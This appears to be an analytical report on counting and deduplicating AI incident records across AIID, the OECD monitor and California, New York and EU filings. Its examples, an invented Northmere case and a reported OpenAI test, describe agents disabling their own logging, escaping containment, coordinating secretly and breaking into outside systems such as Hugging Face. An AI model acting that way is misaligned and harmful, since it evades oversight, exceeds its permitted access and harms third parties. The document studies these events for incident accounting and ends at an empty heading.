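# Duplicate and multiply filed reports in merged AI incident databases

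## Why one AI incident produces several records

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Regulators, international organisations and volunteer groups keep such databases. Some use legally required filings, while others use news articles or public web forms. No single database covers everything, so an analyst counting the incidents in a year has good reason to merge several. The merged database will hold some incidents more than once. Deduplication means finding and combining these repeated records while keeping similar but distinct incidents separate.

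### An invented incident in four databases

Suppose Northmere, a fictional frontier AI company, is running three copies of a coding agent on its own network. On 3 March 2027 the agents switch off the logging of their actions, break into a supplier of appointment software and take eleven clinics offline for nine hours. The outage delays a patient's treatment, which harms her.

Northmere reports the event to the EU and to California within ten days. In April its lawyers conclude that New York's law also applies, so the company files there too. Meanwhile, six newspapers cover the outage, and a database built from news coverage groups their six articles under one entry.

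| Database | Date on the record | Developer named | What the record describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-derived | 5 March | None | A cyberattack on clinics, source unknown |
| EU | 10 March | Northmere | Nine clinics offline, one patient harmed |
| California | 12 March | Northmere | AI agents that disabled their own logging |
| New York | 20 April | Northmere | Unauthorised access; eleven clinics offline |

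An incident is an event, which the analyst wants to count once. A report is one submission or article about that event. The Northmere incident has nine reports, of which three are filings and six are articles. A record is one entry in a database. Northmere has four records, and the news-derived one holds six reports. If the analyst merges the four databases and counts the rows, the Northmere incident will be counted four times.

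The number of incidents depends on the counting unit, which is the rule that fixes what counts as one incident. On 3 March there was one incident if the unit is an attack, eleven if it is an affected clinic, and three if it is an agent run. Anyone counting the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, faces the same choice. An analyst must also decide whether to count near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include them alongside events that did harm, but add that the field had no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025.

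### How duplicates arise

Duplicates are two or more unlinked records that describe the same incident. The best account of how they arise comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects and other problems. National authorities have pooled their pharmacovigilance reports across borders for decades, so they encountered the problem early and have measured it. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* that VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, holds 44 million reports from 160 countries. They identify four ways duplicates arise, and all four have a counterpart in AI.

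**Unlinked updates.** Northmere's first filing in California has gaps, so the company sends a fuller account a month later. If staff log that account as a new submission, California alone now holds two records of the outage. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies or staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes mistakenly code an update as a new report with a new case number. When an update keeps its original case number, a simple rule can remove the older records. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21.6 million raw FDA records and removed 3.4 million by keeping only the latest one under each case number. This method misses updates filed under a new number.

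Several people may report the same incident. In Norway, a patient, a relative or a health worker may report the same reaction to a medicine. Usually only one of them does, according to RxISK's *Do healthcare professionals and patients provide the same kind of information* (2026), but sometimes several do, and they may give different details. The same could happen with AI incidents in California, where developers and members of the public can both confidentially report critical safety incidents through a portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An engineer at the appointment-software firm could therefore file her own report of the outage. She would describe a break-in from outside and might never mention an AI developer.

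A second report of this kind can add useful information. In the US aviation regulator's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, cited by Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources. Deleting the extra record loses such information, which is why drug regulators prefer to merge duplicates into one fuller record.

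**Multiple filing.** One reporter may have to report the same incident to several bodies. *Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (2022) found that seven drug companies made 7.6 million submissions of 2.5 million versions of case reports over three years, an average of three per version. About 12% of transmissions involved versions that went to ten or more health authorities. The copies also differ because authorities do not all receive every update. By the sixth version of a case, at the median company, about 30% of recipients had missed at least one earlier version. Similarly, Northmere's EU filing lists nine clinics and its New York filing lists eleven because the company learned more between the two filings.

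In *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024) call this copying "replication" and distinguish it from duplication. The distinction matters for AI because each authority's count is still correct after multiple filing. California, New York and the EU each record the outage once, and it is overcounted when someone adds the three counts together.

Published cases add to the duplication. When a medical journal describes a reaction to a drug that several companies sell, each company may report the same article. Similarly, if a newspaper describes a fraud committed with an unnamed chatbot, two or three developers might each file a report in case their own model was involved.

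**Copying between databases.** Drug companies in Europe downloaded cases from EudraVigilance, the EU's drug safety database, tidied them and sent them back as "improved versions" with no new facts. A senior regulator asked them to stop because this was creating duplicates, according to Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*.

An entry in one AI incident database can indirectly become the source for an entry in another. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group reports under numbered incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) builds its entries automatically from news. If a journalist writes an article based on an AIID entry, AIM's software can pick the article up. A merged database that imports from both then holds two records that look independent, although everything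 in the AIM entry came from the AIID entry.

The number of duplicates depends heavily on where the reports come from. Kiguba and colleagues give a rate of 2.5% for VigiBase between 2000 and 2010, among reports with enough detail to check, and 11% for those taken from published literature. Janiczak and colleagues found that 901 of 2,297 reports at the FDA (39%) belonged to sets of duplicates, the largest of which held 21. Their sample came from twelve safety reviews of particular drugs and was not meant to represent the whole database. In one review 51 of 54 reports were duplicates, and in another none of 101 were. AI incidents that make the news are probably most like the literature cases, since anyone can read the account and file it again.

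### Duplicates, follow-up reports and related records

A follow-up report updates an earlier report on the same incident. If a shared number links the two, the follow-up improves the record without distorting the incident count. It becomes a duplicate only when that link is lost. The 3.4 million FDA records mentioned above are called duplicates in the source, but they are follow-up reports in the terms used here because their case numbers already linked them.

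Related records, which describe different incidents that share a cause, model, developer or campaign, are harder to tell from duplicates. Suppose the same Northmere agent deletes a retailer's customer database on 14 March and an insurer's on 25 March. These are two incidents, but both filings would name the same company and model and describe the same kind of failure, and Northmere's lawyers might well reuse whole paragraphs.

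Drug regulators distinguish duplicate reports from reports that are merely related. In the EU's reporting format, one field lists other reference numbers for the same case, and another lists distinct but related cases. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) recommends filling in both fields, since a note that two cases are merely linked is good evidence that they are not duplicates. Barrett and colleagues likewise gave the people who labelled their test data a separate category, "otherwise related". It covers reports about members of one family, reports tied to the same lawsuit, reports of the same contaminated product, and reports of reactions in one class of schoolchildren vaccinated together, but not reports about patients who merely took part in the same national vaccination campaign.

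Similar wording does little to show that two reports describe the same event. Barrett and colleagues warn their labellers that related reports can have near-identical narratives. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of newborns with a sore injection site. Even if the vaccination date, reporter, medical history and other drugs all match, a reviewer cannot be certain that two reports concern the same baby, because a single clinic may see many such cases.

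Drug safety has an easier task in one respect, because its counting unit is settled as one patient, one reaction and one point in time. For AI incidents, whether two records are duplicates or only related can depend on the unit. If two of the eleven clinics each report the outage, their records are duplicates for an analyst who counts attacks but related records for one who counts affected clinics. Analysts therefore have to choose the unit before they compare records.

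### Missed matches and wrong merges

A deduplication method can miss a match, leaving two records of one incident unlinked, so that the incident counts twice. It can also wrongly merge records of different incidents, so that an incident disappears from the count.

Suppose an analyst is counting attacks or failures, not victims, in a merged database of ten records. A linking program sorts the records into groups, perhaps by giving each pair a match score that sums the evidence for and against the two being duplicates.

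| Records | What really happened | The program's groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | The clinic outage (California, EU, New York, news) | 1, 2 and 3 together; 4 alone |
| 5, 6 | A chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice (user, developer) | 5 and 6 together |
| 7 | Northmere's agent deletes a retailer's database | 7 and 8 together |
| 8 | Northmere's agent deletes an insurer's database | With 7 |
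| 9 | A thief copies another developer's model | 9 alone |
| 10 | A voice clone defrauds a bank | 10 alone |

Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten records, seven are real duplicates: the six pairs among records 1 to 4, and the pair 5 and 6. The program flags the three pairs among records 1 to 3, as well as 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. All but the last are correct. Record 4, the news record of the outage, doesn't name a developer, so the program misses the three pairs that link it to the filings.

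Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates. Recall is the share of real duplicate pairs that the method flags. In the notation that Barrett and colleagues use:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 4 / (4 + 3) = 57%

A simpler measure, the share of all pairs that the program classifies correctly, would be useless. A program that never flagged anything would classify 38 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 84%, and would find no duplicates. In a large database, where almost every pair is unrelated, its score would approach 100%.

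The program ends up with six groups, which matches the true number of incidents only because two errors cancel. It counts the clinic outage twice and counts the two database deletions as one. An analyst who checked only the total would find nothing wrong, but a table of harms by type would show one clinic outage too many and one data loss too few. The program would have reported seven incidents without the wrong merge and five without the missed match. The three missed pairs added only one incident to the count because they all involve record 4. Precision and recall measure how well a method judges pairs, so an analyst cannot read the error in a yearly total directly from them.

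A method that demands more evidence before linking two records will usually have higher precision and lower recall. The European Medicines Agency tells reviewers to treat cases as separate unless they are certain the cases are duplicates. This makes sense for drug safety, because a wrong merge could hide the only clue that a drug is dangerous. When used to count AI incidents, the same rule raises the total.

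Missed matches and wrong merges distort the count more when a year has only a few incidents. With six incidents, one missed match raises the count by 17% and one wrong merge lowers it by the same amount. A database with thousands of incidents will contain more errors, but an analyst can check a sample of pairs, estimate the method's error rate and adjust the total. Six incidents are too few for this, so the analyst has to find each error individually.

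Drug safety databases have the same problem despite their enormous size, because analysts usually ask about one drug and one reaction. The European Medicines Agency notes that common screening methods can highlight an association based on as few as three reports, so one or two duplicates may be enough to mislead. It cites a study of quinine and low blood platelets in which 20% of 141 reports were duplicates. Janiczak and colleagues note that duplicates may also hide a real signal by inflating the background it is compared against.

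California's first annual report to the legislature on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders will struggle to reconcile that report with the news because the statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, exempts the underlying incident reports from California's public records law. A researcher who has a news record of an outage therefore cannot use that law to obtain the filing and check whether both describe the same event.

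## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack in two public databases

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the breach public on 16 July. Hugging Face then knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model powered it. On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

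AIID has one record of this attack. AIM has at least twelve.

### One incident number in AIID

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) filed the attack under a single number, *Incident 1604*. By late November 2026, that record held 12 reports: three statements by the companies involved, eight news articles and one technical reconstruction by outside researchers.

The reports accumulated over four months. The editors created incident number 1604 on 22 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), an early Japanese copy of the page. Two days later, the database's *ExploitGym* page, named after the test that the agents were taking, listed three reports under that number. Its *OpenAI* page listed four on 12 August. Anyone who counted reports to measure incidents would have seen the count quadruple between July and November, although there was no second attack.

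Some later reports named new victims. Reuters reported on 28 July that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company. WIRED reported that the agents had broken into several other accounts and services during the attack. The editors filed both articles under 1604.

The editors also wrote a dated timeline, which helps readers match the record to articles that mention only one stage of the story. They inferred the incident date of 11 July. Hugging Face had written only that the intruder moved through its systems "over a weekend", and the editors took this to be the weekend before the disclosure.

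In a similar episode in spring 2026, agents apparently linked to OpenAI took over DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, and used it as a message board. The AI Incident Database lists this separately as *Incident 1668*, dated 24 May 2026, with three reports. One of them, an OpenAI post about the Hugging Face attack and other effects on third parties, also appears under Incident 1604. The two records therefore list 15 reports in total, but only 14 different ones.

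Incidents 1604 and 1668 are related because they involve the same developer and the same kind of behaviour. AIID's pages can link to related incidents, and editors choose some of these links by hand. Software adds others by comparing texts, with mixed results. For example, it suggests a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in Arizona as related to the wiki takeover.

### At least twelve entries in AIM

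Each AIM entry has a title, plus a summary and brief reasoning written by AI. The table lists the OECD's entries that describe or include the attack. A duplicate covers only the attack, a partial overlap also covers other victims or incidents, and a consequence records someone's reaction to the attack.

| Date | Title | What the entry adds | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* | First account; no developer named | Duplicate |
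| 21 July | *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* | OpenAI's models as the source | Duplicate |
| 25 July | *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* | The dates 11–13 July; FBI involvement | Duplicate |
| 26 July | *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* | A wrong date, 22 July | Duplicate |
| 28 July | *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* | The Modal Labs customer | Partial overlap |
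| 28 July | *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* | Four other platforms | Partial overlap |
| 31 July | *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* | Other escapes; a wider internal investigation | Partial overlap |
| 6 August | *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* | Months of coordination among the agents | Duplicate |
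| 19 August | *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* | OpenAI's two-week pause | Consequence |
| 23 August | *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* | Events at Meta and Anthropic; Alabama's investigation | Wrong merge |
| 27 August | *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* | A supposed link to a new mode of OpenAI's coding tool | Duplicate |
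| 6 September | *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* | The German wiki | Partial overlap |

The count of twelve is a minimum, because AIM's titles follow no fixed pattern and a search can easily miss an entry. The 26 July title, for example, names neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face.

Seven of the entries are dated July, four August and one September. A chart of these dates would show one July attack spread over three months.

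The six duplicates disagree on the very details that a linking program would compare:

- **Developer.** The OECD's 20 July entry names no developer because the source of the attack was still unknown. A program that required the developer's name to match would leave this entry unlinked, as happened with the news record of the Northmere outage.
- **Date.** The OECD's 26 July entry puts the attack on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. More careful accounts differ too. Hugging Face's investigators recovered actions from 9 to 13 July, with about two and a half days of activity inside the company's own systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives a six-day attack. The start and length depend on whether the preparations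 count.
- **Attacker.** Early entries describe one autonomous agent. The Washington Examiner's figure of 700 comes from a later investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.
- **Harm.** The OECD's 27 August entry contradicts itself. In its summary the model disrupts Hugging Face's operations, but its reasoning classes the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm occurred.

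That last entry is far more likely to be a garbled account of the July attack than a report of a second break-in, although the other eleven entries do not mention Codex or a "Persistent Mode". In the AI Incident Database's late-November list of incidents involving AI agents, *AI agent system developers*, incident 1604 is the only one that harmed Hugging Face.

The OECD's 31 July entry has the same contradiction, because it describes breaches at Hugging Face and Modal but labels the event a hazard. An analyst who kept only entries labelled as incidents would drop these two and still have ten.

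Among the partial overlaps, the agents reached the other victims in both 28 July entries during the same attack, so the entries are repeats when counting attacks but add new information when counting victims.

The 6 September entry covers both the attack and the wiki takeover, a different incident, so an analyst who deletes it as a repeat of the attack also loses its account of the takeover. AIM has a separate entry for the takeover, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dated 4 September. But that entry places the takeover in spring 2024, two years before AIID's date, and reports over 15,000 edits, while the 6 September entry reports more than 18,000 messages. A program that compared only records with similar dates would never link the 4 September entry to AIID's record of the takeover.

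OpenAI's managers decided on the August pause, and it harmed nobody. The OECD nevertheless counts its 19 August entry as an incident because of the agents' earlier behaviour. By the same logic, every news story about a new reaction to the attack could add another incident to AIM.

Adding AIID's record to AIM's twelve gives 13 records of one attack. An analyst who wants to count attacks could reduce them as follows.

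| Step | Records still counted as the attack |
|---|---|
| Merge the two databases | 13 |
| Link AIM's six duplicates and AIID's record | 7 |
| Link the two 28 July entries on further victims | 5 |
| Attach OpenAI's pause to the attack | 4 |
| Split the entries of 31 July, 23 August and 6 September | 1 |

An analyst who finds every plain duplicate will therefore still count the attack seven times. Linking also won't work for the last step, because those three entries each cover more than one incident and the analyst has to divide them.

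### An AIM entry that joins three companies' incidents

The OECD's 23 August entry wrongly merges separate incidents. According to its summary, models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic escaped from controlled environments and attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face", and these events led Alabama to investigate.

AIID has at least five incident numbers for the events in the AIM entry. Incident 1604 covers OpenAI's attack, and 1649 covers a Meta model that exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a test. Incidents 1627, 1628 and 1629 cover three Anthropic models that broke into real companies during cybersecurity tests. An analyst who relied on the AIM entry alone would count one incident instead of at least five.

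A reader of the AIM entry could also easily conclude that models from all three companies attacked Hugging Face, although AIID attributes that attack to OpenAI's models alone. The investigation was also narrower than the summary suggests. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announces a subpoena to OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face. The investigation resulted from only one of the five incidents, so an analyst who counted investigations by developer from the AIM entry would wrongly count it against Meta and Anthropic too.

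Mixed entries can cause further errors when a program links records in chains, grouping two records because each resembles a third. The 23 August entry resembles records of the OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic incidents, and the 6 September entry resembles records of both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki takeover. Together they could pull six AIID incidents (1604, 1627, 1628, 1629, 1649 and 1668) into one group. The program would then remove every duplicate of the Hugging Face attack but also lose five other incidents.

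It is safer to list a mixed entry under each incident it mentions and not let it start its own group. AIID's editors did this with OpenAI's post about the attack and its other effects on third parties, which appears under both incidents 1604 and 1668.

### Counting by attack, organisation, agent and loss of control

The figure of one incident assumes that the counting unit is an attack. Other units give different figures for the same events in July.

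| Counting unit | Count | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | How often did agents under test attack outsiders? |
| Organisation breached | About 5 | How many organisations did the attack affect? |
| Agent taking part | About 700 | How large was the attack? |
| Loss-of-control episode | 1 of more than 80 | How often did OpenAI lose control of agents during testing? |

The figure of five comes from the OECD's second 28 July entry, which mentions Hugging Face and four other platforms. It is correct only if Modal Labs is one of those four. Even then, "breached" may mislead, because the agents entered a customer's account at Modal, not Modal's core platform. OpenAI could be a sixth. The public broadcaster KQED describes the models moving between machines inside OpenAI's research network before they reached the internet, and AIID lists OpenAI among the organisations harmed.

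Counting the agents also requires a rule about which ones took part. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a secret board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. It makes sense to count the 1,200 when studying how agents coordinate, but only the 700 when studying the attack itself.

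The figure of 80 comes from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. IBTimes UK's other article on the lawsuit reports that his office described at least 80 "cyber incidents". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes a third version from the complaint, which says OpenAI admitted that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing."

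These descriptions are not interchangeable, because an agent can escape control without attacking anyone. The complaint describes an agent that left its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, which is a loss of control but not an attack on the scale of July's. IBTimes UK notes that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that it is based on what OpenAI told the state, without separate confirmation of each case. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

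The figure can't be a count of agents either, since about 700 took part in the July attack alone. The press accounts of the complaint don't explain what OpenAI treated as one loss of control. AIID has a single incident, number 1799, for OpenAI agents that posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites "in 53 Instances". This incident would make up about two thirds of the 80 if OpenAI counted each posting as a separate loss of control, but about 1% if it counted them all as one.

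Public sources show only some of these episodes. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time California sued, about a third of the 80 it reported to investigators. AIID lists at least ten incident numbers for episodes it attributes to OpenAI's own agents. The three counts could differ because they use different units, because some information is missing, or both.

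Adding California's 80 incidents to AIID's total would create more duplicates. Both counts include the Hugging Face attack. The complaint also cites incidents at the RubyGems software registry, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and AIID has assigned incident numbers to episodes at all three, so at least four incidents would probably be counted twice. An analyst cannot remove the remaining duplicates without a list of the 80, and California says OpenAI has provided little information beyond the number.

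AIID doesn't use a consistent unit when it numbers incidents. It assigns three numbers to the break-ins by three Anthropic models at three companies, but only one, 1700, to Google's Gemini accessing three companies' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The editors may have separated the Anthropic cases because a different model was responsible for each. AIID also assigns a single number, 1766, to a cybercriminal's use of AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites.

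This affects comparisons between developers. The next table covers break-ins at outside organisations during the developers' cybersecurity evaluations. It includes a fourth Anthropic case, number 1685, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to another organisation's system.

| Developer | AIID incident numbers | Outside organisations breached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | About 5 |
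| Anthropic | 4 | At least 4 |
| Google | 1 | 3 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 |

Counted by incident number, Anthropic has four times as many break-ins as OpenAI, and Google has the same number as Meta. Counted by organisation affected, OpenAI is slightly ahead of Anthropic, and Google has three times as many as Meta. OpenAI's lead is uncertain because a malicious software package published by one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 real systems, and AIID's summary doesn't give the number of organisations that owned them.

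## One incident, three authorities: California, New York and the EU

From 1 January 2027, a frontier AI developer whose model injures someone may have to report the same incident to California, New York and the EU. To count it once, an analyst has to link the three filings. Linking them depends on the fields each law requires and on how far the laws cover the same incidents.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains its full text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from SB 53, but the state legislature rewrote the act to match. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the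 new wording.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the deadlines in days. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply.

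### What each law requires

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of frontier models | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, "as applicable", national authorities |
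| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination that it occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Required items | Four | The same four | Nine, with seven due in the initial report |
| Later reports | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
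| Reports from the public | Yes | Yes | Signatories tell users and others about any direct channels |

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any one of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion in property, in a single incident.
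- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California and New York both require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That authority can be a police force, so the incident may also leave a record outside the AI reporting system.

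The EU defines a serious incident by its outcome. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists four such outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code, developers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines also apply when a developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause.

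The EU rules are less clear about when national authorities also receive the report. Article 55 requires this "as appropriate" and the Code "as applicable", while ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, mentions the Commission and national authorities without qualification. A developer that reads the recital literally could send one report to the Commission and copies to several member states.

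Article 73 of the AI Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as a company that builds a medical product on someone else's model. These providers report to national market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). When that duty applies, one injury could lead to a report from the company that built the product and another from the company that trained the model. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission asked the public for examples of how Article 73 interacts with other reporting rules.

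Illinois has become the third US state with such a law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats say developers must report within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, so a single incident will produce two records in one state. This duty starts on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. Reports of an outage like Northmere's could then reach five authorities, even if no national authority in the EU receives a copy.

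### Fields that could link the filings

California and New York require incident reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Neither list includes the developer's name, the model or the victim. A developer will presumably identify itself when it files, but a member of the public may not know which developer was involved.

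The Code requires much more information. The initial report covers the start and end dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can follow.

| Item | California and New York | Either state and the EU |
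|---|---|---|
| Date | One date in each filing | One date against a start and an end |
| Description | Possibly identical wording | Short statement against a chain of events |
| Kind of incident | Same four categories | Legal category against a description of harm |
| Internal use | In both | Not a separate item in the EU |
| Model | In neither | In the EU only |
| Incident number | In neither | In neither |
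| Other authorities notified | In neither | In neither |

An analyst with access to the filings would find the two state filings easiest to match, because Northmere could paste the same statement into both. But filings with identical wording could still describe separate but related incidents. To match a state filing with an EU one, the analyst would have to rely mainly on the date and the description.

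The lists are minimum requirements, so the forms can include more. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal would expect the template to have a field marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. With such a field, the AI Office could tell that a filing is a follow-up, but it would still need a shared number to know which incident the filing updates.

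If an incident takes 100 days to resolve after the initial report, the developer must send the AI Office at least three updates, on days 28, 56 and 84, and then a final report. The AI Office will then have at least five reports of one incident, while California and New York might each have only one, because amended reports there are optional. An analyst who compares the latest EU report with a state's only report may therefore be comparing the results of a finished investigation with an early account of the incident.

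Unusually, New York will require large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to file a disclosure statement listing every name under which they do business. Officials could use these statements to recognise when two reports naming different companies concern the same developer.

Two other provisions of the Code affect the count. Signatories agree to look for serious incidents in media reports and incident databases, so an entry in AIID could prompt an EU filing. They may also add similar incidents to the report on the first one, if these occur within the reporting deadlines. If Northmere's two database deletions, eleven days apart, both did serious harm to property, the company could describe them in one EU report, and anyone counting reports would miss one of the incidents.

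### Why the dates disagree

Each law starts its clock at a different moment. Suppose the Northmere outage unfolded as follows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Deadline it sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agents break in and take the clinics offline | None |
| 6 March | Northmere traces the attack to its own agents | EU: 11 March, five days later |
| 9 March | Northmere learns that a patient was injured | New York: 12 March, 72 hours later; California: 24 March, 15 days later |

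The EU reporting period starts on 6 March, when Northmere knows that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. In this example, the California and New York periods start on 9 March, when the company learns of the injury that makes the loss of control a critical safety incident.

Northmere filed with the EU on 10 March and with California on 12 March, both on time. It filed in New York on 20 April, 39 days late. Its lawyers took until April to conclude that New York's law applied, but the reporting period starts when a developer has the facts about the incident, even if its lawyers have not yet decided whether the law applies.

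If each authority published only the filing date, the EU and New York records would be dated 41 days apart, and a program that compared only records from the same month would never pair them. The date of occurrence, which all three authorities require, works better. Even that date can be uncertain. Accounts of when the Hugging Face attack began, for example, differ by days. The EU's start and end dates help because an analyst can check whether a state's single date falls between them.

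People also confuse these dates when they describe the rules. An analysis of SB 53 for a California State Assembly committee described the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from the incident's discovery. An official who made the same mistake on a form could enter the discovery date as the incident date.

### Why the three authorities receive different incidents

The three authorities would have different lists of incidents even if every developer complied fully with the reporting rules. The next table shows how those rules apply to five invented incidents set in 2027.

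| Incident | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that runs in all three places escapes its developer's control and seriously injures a patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model hides its actions from its developer, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A model unlawfully screens out thousands of job applicants because of their ethnicity | No | No | Yes |
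| A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations contributes to a death | No | No | Yes |
| A model built and used only in California escapes control and injures a laboratory worker | Yes | No | Unclear |

As the example of the deceptive model shows, the state laws are broader than the EU's in one respect. They can require a report before anyone is hurt, while the EU requires a harmful outcome. Under the Code, a near miss appears only as background to a serious incident.

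In most other respects the EU's duty is broader. It covers violations of fundamental rights, and it applies to models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power in California's threshold. California does not require developers to report incidents involving these smaller models but encourages it, so some of these incidents may appear in its records.

Whether the laboratory injury must be reported depends on geography. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that California's law has no such express limit and may therefore apply outside the state. The EU entry is unclear because the Code covers development before a model's release, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies that supply models to the EU market.

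Reports from the public reduce the overlap further. The engineer at Northmere's supplier might report the outage to California but not to New York. Both states must review reports from developers but don't have to review those from the public. If New York's staff read a public report and California's do not, the same incident could appear in New York's annual total but not in California's.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

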